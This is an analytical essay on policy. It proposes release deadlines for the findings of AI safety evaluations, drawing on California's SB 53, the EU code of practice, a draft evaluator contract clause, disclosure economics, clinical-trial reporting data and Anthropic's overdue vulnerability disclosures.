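California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a report when they launch a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A test showing that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to individual users would normally fall outside this definition.

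The developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The description is rather like an existence notice, because it tells readers that something is missing and roughly why. But the developer only has to keep the unredacted text for at least five years, and has no duty to release it afterwards. A developer could redact a finding in 2026 as a threat to public safety, fix the flaw the next month and delete the original in 2031. The rule also covers only what the developer wrote in the document, so it doesn't apply to a finding that was left out altogether.

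SB 53 is stricter about reporting to the authorities. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The state's public records law does not cover these reports, so journalists can't use it to obtain them. From 2027 the office is to publish an annual report on incidents, containing only anonymised and aggregated information.

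New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, similarly gives regulators more information than the public. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model that poses systemic risk. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The code also requires outside evaluation, except for models already shown to be comparably safe and companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, evaluators must follow strict confidentiality protocols.

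According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed rules that would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. Evaluators would be rated and assigned so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient one.

| Rule | When to tell the authorities | When to tell the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovering a critical incident; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Risk summary at launch; no date for redacted text |
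| EU code of practice | First report within 2 to 15 days of learning of a serious incident, depending on the harm | No fixed date; a summary where needed |
| Anthropic's proposal | 15 days after a serious incident | A risk report at least every six months |

Lawmakers can set short deadlines for reporting findings to regulators because regulators can keep them confidential. Such a report gives defenders time to act before an unfixed hazard becomes public, and it informs someone outside the company of the problem. But the regulator may have its own reasons to withhold the findings, as the unpublished red-teaming report of 2024 suggests.

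None of these rules requires a developer to publish a withheld finding once the reason for withholding it has lapsed. A modest amendment to SB 53 could require each redaction to carry a review date, and require the developer to restore the text if the original reason no longer applied. Developers could conveniently do this in a six-monthly report like the one Anthropic proposes. Each report could list the redactions from earlier reports, with the text of those whose reason had lapsed and a new justification for the rest.

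SB 53 also protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company. These employees are often the only people who know what the developer left out. But the law doesn't protect them if they tell a newspaper, so a finding may stay secret even after an employee reports it to the authorities.

### Government institutes

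A government institute also often depends on developers for access, because much of its testing before launch is voluntary. The developer may therefore insist on confidentiality, and ministers or officials may also stop publication for their own reasons.

The institutes have not settled what to publish. In an account of discussions on third-party evaluation, UK AISI says that what to share and what to withhold is an open question, at least for tests of worrying capabilities. UK AISI also summarises a blog post in which Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible. Evaluators would explain the purpose and method of each test but withhold sensitive details, such as weapons datasets and what they had learned about jailbreaks. The summary gives no time limit for withholding these details. By contrast, an assessment that US officials classify does have a time limit, which is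 ten years by default.

A legislature could bind an institute more easily than it could bind a company. It could require the institute to publish a result and a summary on a set date unless an outside panel approved an exception, and forbid it to sign access agreements that conflict with this requirement. A minister could still pressure officials to ask for an exception, but the officials would have to make the request to the panel before a deadline.

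### What reformers have proposed

Four proposals would improve how people report dangerous AI findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want better NDAs and a clearinghouse for jailbreaks. Longpre and Appel want a coordination centre for AI flaws of all kinds. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a tool that sends one report to many recipients. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes an early-warning scheme for capabilities that could threaten public safety.

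| Proposal | Release deadline | Who would have to publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longpre and Appel | Yes, set by the centre for each sensitive flaw | The centre would pass the report on to the public |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave | A limited embargo of unstated length | The clearinghouse, but only statistics |
| FLARE-AI | None of its own | Nobody |
| O'Brien and colleagues | None | Nobody |

Longpre and Appel come closest to a true release deadline. The centre they propose would send a report to everyone who could help, including data providers, app developers and government agencies, and "eventually, after a delayed disclosure period", to the public. They don't say how long the period should be or what would stop the centre from granting repeated extensions, but the centre would at least not be reporting on its own product.

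Barton-Cooper and Gleave would allow "reasonable time to fix" and then help researchers publish. A researcher who lost interest, or took a job with the developer, could leave the finding unpublished. The clearinghouse could still publish its statistics on each model without the researcher's help. If one developer took 200 days on average and its competitors took 20, the public would find out. But the statistics would not identify individual unpublished findings, and an average can hide a very bad case.

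Another proposal would let researchers appeal if they think a developer has underrated their jailbreak. An independent expert would regrade it, and company leaders who overruled the expert would have to sign off on the decision and count it in the published statistics. The same approach would work for deadline extensions.

FLARE-AI covers an earlier step, reporting the flaw. Longpre and colleagues designed it so that someone who finds a flaw in several models can fill in one form instead of many, and can also keep the completed report and distribute it themselves. The tool could still lead to a deadline indirectly, because it can send reports to CERT/CC, which has a 45-day deadline for publishing software flaws. But CERT/CC might well refuse to publish a working jailbreak that soon.

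O'Brien and colleagues have the opposite worry, that information about dangerous capabilities will become public before defenders have had "maximal time" to respond. Under their scheme, whoever finds such a capability would report it to a coordinator in the US government, who would pass serious cases to the agencies able to respond. In one of their two scenarios, a model turns out before launch to be good at cyberattacks, and the government and developers use the same skill to protect critical infrastructure.

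A scheme that aims for the longest possible head start has no natural stopping point, because defenders could nearly always use another month. Its designers also built on a reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. But early warning could be combined with a release deadline. If the finder told defenders on the first day, a 90-day deadline would give them 90 days' notice, and a panel could allow more time if they were making progress on a fix.

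### A clause for evaluation contracts

METR's arrangement with Anthropic already has several of the necessary terms, including publication without approval and the right to object publicly to redactions. A contract would also need a duty to publish, a deadline for doing so, and an end date for each redaction. Such a contract might read as follows.

> 1. The evaluator will record each safety finding and send it to the developer and the custodian on the same day. Within a week it will publish a notice that the finding exists, with the release date and a hash of the record.
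> 2. Whether or not the developer has released the model, the evaluator will publish the result, a summary of the method, and the dates on which it reported the finding and the developer fixed it. It will do so 90 days after the report or 14 days after an outside tester confirms the fix, whichever comes first.
> 3. The developer may ask for cuts until 7 days before publication, but only to protect customer data, legal advice or the trade secrets listed in Annex A, or to remove details that would give real help to someone seeking to cause harm. If it does not ask in time, the evaluator will publish without cuts.
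> 4. The panel named in Annex B will settle disputes about cuts. If it has not decided by the release date, the evaluator will publish without the disputed words.
> 5. The evaluator may say what kind of material the developer cut, whether its conclusions depend on it, and whether it agrees with the cut. Each cut ends after 12 months unless the panel renews it.
> 6. The full method, prompts and outputs will stay secret for as long as the panel finds them dangerous. The panel will review them on the release date and set a date for the next review.
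> 7. If publishing even the result would be dangerous, the panel may postpone it by up to 3 months at a time while defenders work on a fix, but not beyond 12 months from the date of the record.
> 8. The evaluator may at any time disclose a finding in confidence to a government authority or to another developer whose model may have the same flaw.
> 9. If the evaluator does not publish on time, the custodian will. The developer will not sue the evaluator or custodian, withhold payment or end access because either has followed this clause.
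> 10. The custodian is a party to this contract. The developer and evaluator may not change or cancel this clause without the custodian's written consent, and the clause continues after the contract ends.

Suppose the evaluator records and reports a finding on 1 June 2027, while the model is still in testing. If an outside tester confirms a fix on 20 June, the developer has until 27 June to ask for cuts, and the result comes out on 4 July. If the developer does nothing, the result comes out on 30 August, and any cuts agreed for that version lapse on 30 August 2028 unless the panel renews them. No postponement of the result can run past 1 June 2028.

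The tenth paragraph matters because both sides may later want to stay silent. An evaluator hoping for another contract could agree to drop the deadline as soon as a finding proved embarrassing, and if only the evaluator and the developer had signed, nobody else could object. A custodian that gets no business from the developer has less reason to agree. It would need independent funding, since an annual fee from the developer would give it the same incentive as the evaluator.

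Under the third paragraph, a developer that misses the deadline for requesting cuts can no longer request them. The sixth paragraph limits the damage from an honest mistake, because the prompts and outputs stay secret unless the panel releases them.

A deadline might reveal a product the developer has not announced, so the notice and the first report could use a code name for the model until launch, or for 12 months if there is no launch. Readers would learn less from a report on "model K", but the custodian would know the model's real name, and the evaluator would have a reason to publish it later.

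Bounty programmes could use a much shorter version. Few individual jailbreakers could run a hash ledger or argue before a panel, so the company that hosts the bounty could automatically record each submission and its date. After 90 days, the host would publish the flaw's severity and how long it took to fix. The participant would then be free to discuss both, though the prompt could stay secret. A developer could make this change by adding one paragraph to its current NDA.

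No evaluation contract covers a finding by the developer's own staff. The developer could sign a similar agreement with a custodian, promising to deposit every finding above a certain severity from tests it had registered in advance. The custodian could publish each finding at its deadline, and could sue if the developer stopped making deposits. The agreement should also let employees tell the custodian about a missing finding without breaking their confidentiality terms.

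## Whether a deadline would deter burial

When a bad result comes in, a developer that has agreed to a release deadline can publish it, miss the deadline, or arrange its testing so that it never has much to publish. The choice depends largely on how burying the result would affect the developer, compared with the alternatives.

### When burial stops paying

Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak in a model it already sells. Fixing it would cost $3 million, and publishing the finding after the fix would cost another $4 million in lost sales. If the developer fixes the flaw secretly and the story comes out anyway, the embarrassment of having hidden it from customers would cost $8 million. If the developer does nothing and the story comes out, the cost would be $20 million. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

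Let *p* be the chance that an employee, another researcher or a custodian makes the finding public against the developer's wishes.

| Choice | Expected cost ($ million) | *p* = 10% | *p* = 40% | *p* = 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix and publish | 3 + 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Fix and hide | 3 + 8*p* | 3.8 | 6.2 | 11 |
| Do nothing and hide | 20*p* | 2 | 8 | 20 |

Without a deadline, the chance *p* that the finding becomes public might be only 10%, and doing nothing costs least. Once *p* passes 25%, a secret fix costs less than doing nothing, and once it passes 50%, publishing costs least. If a custodian is certain to publish the finding on the release date, *p* is 100%, so publishing costs the developer less than burying the finding.

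In this example, a developer that only half believes in the deadline fixes the flaw, but the finding stays unpublished. Users are safer, but they never learn that they bought a flawed model or how long the developer took to fix it.

A short delay can make it cheaper for a developer to disclose a flaw. Publishing in the week of a launch might cost $12 million instead of $4 million, which would bring the total cost of fixing and publishing to $15 million. If the developer can wait 90 days, the total falls back to $7 million. Part of that saving comes at the expense of customers who buy the model in the meantime without knowing about the flaw.

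A long delay weakens the threat of release. If a company discounts future costs by 15% a year, a $20 million embarrassment ten years away is equivalent to a cost of about $5 million today. Fixing the problem and publishing now would cost $7 million, so even a certain release after ten years, the default term for classified documents, would not deter the company from burying the finding. Managers who expect to leave before the release have even less reason to care about it.

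### How outsiders read silence

A developer might publish bad results even without a deadline if customers treated silence as bad news. Two economists developed this argument separately, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

Suppose five developers have tested their safeguards and scored 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. They can hide a score but can't fake one. If they all stay silent, customers assume the average of 60, so the developers with 80 and 100 gain by publishing. The three still silent have an average of 40, so the one with 60 publishes next. That leaves an average of 30, and the one with 40 publishes too. Only the developer with 20 stays silent, and customers can work out its score.

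*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) showed that this can fail when customers don't know whether a silent company has anything to disclose. Suppose there are now ten developers, two at each level of safety, and only one of each pair has run the test. If the tested developers with 60 or more publish, seven stay silent. Five of these never tested and average 60, and the other two scored 20 and 40, so the average for all seven is about 51. The developer with 40 therefore gains by withholding its result, because customers will assume it is as safe as the average silent developer.

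If nine in ten developers had run the test, customers would expect a developer that published nothing to have scored about 34, so a developer that scored 40 would publish. Anything that tells outsiders which tests took place, such as a register or an existence notice, similarly gives developers more reason to publish.

Commentators on AI companies already face Dye's problem. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 account of the risks from its models and found it moderately encouraging, provided that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Outside readers have to add that condition to any report a developer writes about itself.

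A good reason for secrecy also shields a silent company from suspicion. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) showed that when publishing is itself costly, companies with middling results stay silent too, so outsiders can't assume the worst. Developers have a similar reason to withhold a dangerous AI finding, because publishing it could help an attacker. A release deadline limits how long they can use that reason. Outsiders can infer little from silence before the date, but if it continues afterward, they can reasonably ask what the developer is hiding.

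Even with a deadline, customers may not infer that an overdue finding is bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which people who received no information were not suspicious enough, and those who withheld it profited. An overdue AI finding may therefore not hurt the developer until a journalist or regulator points it out.

### Clinical trials with a legal deadline

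Medicine has tried a legal deadline on a large scale. A 2007 US law requires sponsors of most drug and device trials to submit results to a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of collecting the main data. Detailed rules took effect in January 2017. A sponsor still seeking approval for a product can file a certificate that delays the results until 30 days after the regulator's decision, but no later than two years after filing. Sponsors can also request more time for good cause.

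In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials with results due under these rules. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 trials (41%) and late for another 964. The remaining 1,523 had no results, though some of their deadlines had passed only shortly before the count ended in September 2019. Regulators had not fined anyone.

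Reporting improved after the law's early years. Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues (2015), in *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that sponsors of only 13% of trials likely to be covered had reported within a year of completion. The two groups of trials are not identical, and the 2017 rules made it clearer who had to report, so the rise to 41% may be due to better rules as well as more pressure.

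Publicity had a limited effect. Goldacre's team had been naming sponsors with overdue trials on a public website since early 2018, but compliance did not improve after July of that year. Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other sponsors outside industry and the US government, even though companies might seem to have the most to hide. Sponsors that ran many trials also did much better than those that ran few. A large sponsor can employ staff to submit results, while a university researcher may have moved on to another project, so much of the late reporting was probably due to neglect rather than concealment.

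Later figures were not much better. The US health department's inspector general checked 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, with results due in 2019 and 2020. Researchers submitted results on time for 35, late for 12 and not at all for 25 (*The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial Results Were Reported in Accordance With Federal Requirements*, Office of Inspector General, 2022).

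A sponsor that fails to report trial results can be fined up to $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, but only after the Food and Drug Administration has sent a formal notice and given it 30 days to comply. The agency sent its first such notice in April 2021, more than four years after the detailed rules took effect. If a sponsor sees a one in a thousand chance of paying the maximum daily fine for a year, its expected fine is $3,650, which is less than the cost of the staff time needed to prepare the results.

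Clinical trials are an imperfect analogy for AI evaluations. Sponsors register their trials in advance, so anyone can see which results are missing, and the results are seldom dangerous to publish. A deadline for AI findings would lack the first advantage unless developers also registered their tests, and it would lack the second either way. However, a regulator would have only a handful of frontier developers to watch, instead of thousands of trial sponsors.

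### Anthropic's overdue reports

Deadlines that companies set for themselves, with no fines for missing them, have a shorter track record. Anthropic gave itself 90 days to publish the flaws that Claude finds in other people's software. On 9 June 2026, less than three weeks after the company opened its public ledger, Garrity counted ten findings that were past the deadline and still secret. Another 168 would reach the deadline within 30 days, and he called those the real test of whether Anthropic would follow its policy.

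Anthropic did not update the ledger again until about the end of August, so readers could not see in time what had happened to the 168. That month Open Source Security (2026), a podcast, asked Garrity where the vulnerabilities from Project Glasswing were, since they should have been going public by then. Even after the update, an entry could look punctual when it had come out weeks late, because the ledger's reveal dates were unreliable.

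Progress stayed slow in the autumn. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity, counted 217 ledger entries marked as fixed on 2 November, only 15 more than in September. The 629 patches counted on Anthropic's dashboard were still only 12% of the flaws it had reported. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, so they knew about most of the flaws but had fixed few of them.

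On 16 November, Anthropic gave maintainers 30 extra days on overdue serious flaws and promised to publish the reports on its dashboard after that. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, noted that these flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one.

Anthropic did not say how many reports were overdue, and from its published counts, the number of overdue serious flaws could be anywhere from a few to hundreds. It had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, and all of those had passed 90 days by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, 967 would remain unpatched. But Anthropic sent 1,129 of the early reports without a human check, at the maintainers' request. Some will have been false alarms or duplicates, and the 90-day deadline may not have applied to them.

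By 21 November the dashboard had not changed since the 2 November version, so it showed none of the overdue reports. The extra 30 days run until about 16 December, so this does not mean Anthropic broke its new promise.

Anthropic missed its deadline even though the flaws were in other people's software, which suggests that overload and sympathy alone can cause an organization to miss a voluntary deadline.

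The deadline did make the delay visible. Garrity could count overdue entries because Anthropic had published both a time limit and a ledger. Five months later the company acknowledged the problem and set a new date, though it is unknown whether his criticism caused this. Nobody could have made the same count under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which says the company usually publishes a flaw only after the vendor or maintainer explicitly consents.

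### The case for mercy to maintainers

Many of the people who have to fix these flaws are volunteers who did not ask for the reports. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber says that Project Glasswing sent maintainers 530 critical and high-severity flaws in about a month, and that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Maintainers also have to work out which reports are real. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had gone through or published by early November, he had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to decide on nine. Other projects have had a better experience. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Anton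 Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation says the reports he received were as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

Suppose a volunteer can fix two flaws a week and receives 45 genuine reports on the same day. By day 90 she has fixed about 26, and the other 19 are published unfixed. With a 30-day deadline, about 36 are published unfixed. She is already working as fast as she can, so the shorter deadline exposes her users without speeding up the fixes. In the earlier example, a deadline worked because the developer could afford the fix but preferred not to pay for it.

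There is also little sign so far that attackers are using these flaws. VulnCheck linked 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited two of them. That count covers only catalogued flaws and known attacks, so it leaves out any undetected use of flaws that are still secret. Garrity also found 18 flaws on the September ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Someone else had evidently found those first, which is the main danger of waiting.

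The best way to avoid overloading a project is to send it fewer reports at once. Anthropic says it tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending many reports, and it includes a suggested patch where it can. But flaws waiting in Anthropic's queue also remain secret, and their disclosure deadlines have not started. Publishing the number of flaws in the queue and the number of extensions granted, with a reason for each extension, would let outsiders distinguish delays meant to relieve projects from neglect.

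A large AI developer has a weaker claim to leniency. It chose to sell the model, earns money from it, and can hire people to fix it. It might still receive more jailbreaks than it can handle, and an extension would then be reasonable, as long as someone other than the developer decides whether to grant it.

### What AI evaluations show directly

None of this evidence comes from a release deadline on findings about AI models, because no leading developer is known to have adopted one. The incentive example and the disclosure theory are general arguments about how companies behave. The evidence on clinical trials and software flaws involves real deadlines, but for other kinds of information.

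Most of the direct evidence concerns what happens without a deadline. Bounty contracts at Anthropic and OpenAI impose secrecy with no end date, and NIST never published its 2024 red-teaming report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that these two companies are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or have no such programme. This evidence shows that findings are easy to bury, but it doesn't show how much burial a deadline would prevent.

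There is one disputed case of a developer missing a publication duty it had set for itself. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a critical post on a discussion forum, argues that the company broke its own safety policy when it let outsiders use the model. The author points out that Anthropic said it had given Mythos to a small group of external customers, and that launch partners were already offering testimonials when it announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, so they must have had the model before then. If the author has read the policy correctly, Anthropic missed a duty to publish about its own model, not just about other people's software.

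### Ways round a deadline

A developer can avoid an embarrassing release without openly breaking its promise by publishing on time and saying almost nothing, for example that testing "identified areas for improvement". The best defence is to require a fixed form. ClinicalTrials.gov requires sponsors to fill in tables of participants, outcomes and harmful side effects, so they can't submit only a vague paragraph. A form for AI findings could require the exact model version, the score, the comparison score, and the dates of the report and the fix. A custodian could check the answers against the original record.

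Too much detail can also hide a result. Zvi complains of having to read another 186 pages of Anthropic's risk reporting every so often. A mandatory one-page form at the front of each report would solve much of this problem. It would not help if the developer had chosen a test too easy to be informative. Outsiders can detect that only if they can see or repeat the test.

A developer could also avoid the deadline by claiming that the finding will always be dangerous. An outside panel that reviews exemptions can reject most such claims if it judges the result and the method separately, because a developer can seldom argue that the date of a fix would help an attacker. This review is less effective when the panel depends on the developer for access to the model, since the developer can then influence what the panel sees. A government can also classify a finding and keep it secret, whatever a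 contract says.

A developer could keep the deadline period from starting by calling a result preliminary. Anthropic's handling of unchecked software reports shows how this could happen without bad intent. Its free scanning service, OSS Scanner, sends findings to maintainers without human review, and Help Net Security reports that these have no mandatory 90-day deadline. A 90-day period may begin later, if Anthropic validates the finding and tells the maintainers. According to Zorz, Anthropic has not said which deadline, if any, covers unreviewed findings under its new policy. By 2 November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, without an outside firm's check.

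Stenberg's experience shows that there are good reasons to treat unchecked reports differently, but an AI evaluator could set a deadline for the check too. Within 30 days of recording a preliminary result, the evaluator would have to confirm it, reject it with a reason, or let the ordinary deadline run from the original date. An outsider should read a sample of the rejected results, as with withdrawn ledger entries. VulnCheck had counted 419 withdrawn entries on Anthropic's ledger by November. With these rules, a developer could gain at most a month by calling a finding preliminary.

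A developer can also refuse to receive reports of safety problems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the routes Google offers for reporting a harmful answer. One is a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and Google does not acknowledge reports made with it. Another is a form for legal complaints, which warns that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Neither has a place to explain how a jailbreak works. If a deadline ran from the developer's acknowledgement, the deadline for an unacknowledged report would never start. It should therefore run from the moment the finder sends a timestamped report, as Project Zero's does.

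A developer's refusal to give access to its model is harder to counter, because if one evaluator insists on a right to publish, the developer can hire another that doesn't. Evaluators could agree to demand the same clause, and governments could buy only from developers that accept it. METR's terms with Anthropic show that a strong evaluator can win some publication rights, although the company later redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. Researchers can test the ordinary version of a publicly sold model without the developer's help, unless it suspends their accounts. But outsiders can't test a model the company uses only internally unless a law requires access.

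Employees may also test a model without writing down what they find, for fear of lawsuits. The industry seems to worry about liability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI retreated after a public backlash. The episode shows that OpenAI wanted protection from lawsuits, but it doesn't show that the company avoided keeping records.

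Lawmakers could make it less risky for developers to record findings by barring plaintiffs from using a finding as proof of negligence if the developer recorded it promptly, fixed the problem and published the finding on time. US law already gives hospitals similar protection. Their reports of errors to patient safety organisations generally can't be used as evidence in a lawsuit. But people harmed by a model might lose evidence they need. A narrower rule could protect the report but let courts see the underlying test logs.

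Automatic logging would also help, because many evaluations run on software that can save every prompt and answer. It would miss a jailbreak that an employee tries by hand on an unlogged copy of the model and mentions to a manager only in conversation. Legal protection for whistleblowers would give that employee a way to speak up, but she would still have to be willing to risk her career. No safeguard adequately covers the case in which both she and the manager prefer to say nothing.

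A developer can avoid a deadline most simply by not testing, and a strict deadline can make this more attractive. Suppose a test has a 30% chance of revealing the jailbreak from the earlier example, and testing is worth $1 million to the developer for other reasons, such as reassuring customers. If the developer doesn't test, there is a 10% chance that a flaw already in the model comes to light, which would cost the developer $15 million. This is less than the earlier $20 million because the developer can truthfully say it didn't know.

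| Choice | Calculation ($ million) | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't test | 0.3 × 0.1 × 15 | 0.45 |
| Test, then do nothing and hide any flaw | 0.3 × 2 − 1 | −0.40 |
| Test, with certain release of any flaw | 0.3 × 7 − 1 | 1.10 |

This developer tests and buries what it finds when there is no deadline, but it would stop testing if release by a deadline were certain and testing were optional. That would be worse for users because even the developer would no longer know about the flaw. A penalty of more than $650,000 for skipping the test would make testing the cheaper choice again. The penalty could be a fine or the loss of a large customer that buys only tested models.

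So a release deadline needs to be paired with a duty to test. The EU code of practice already requires outside evaluation in many cases, and a register of planned tests would reveal any that a developer dropped. Neither can make a developer test thoroughly. A red team that expects every success to cost its employer $7 million might stop after two days instead of two weeks. A rule could set a minimum number of hours, and independent researchers could look for what the company missed once the model is on sale. But before launch, outsiders have little way to tell whether a model is safe or its own testers avoided finding problems.
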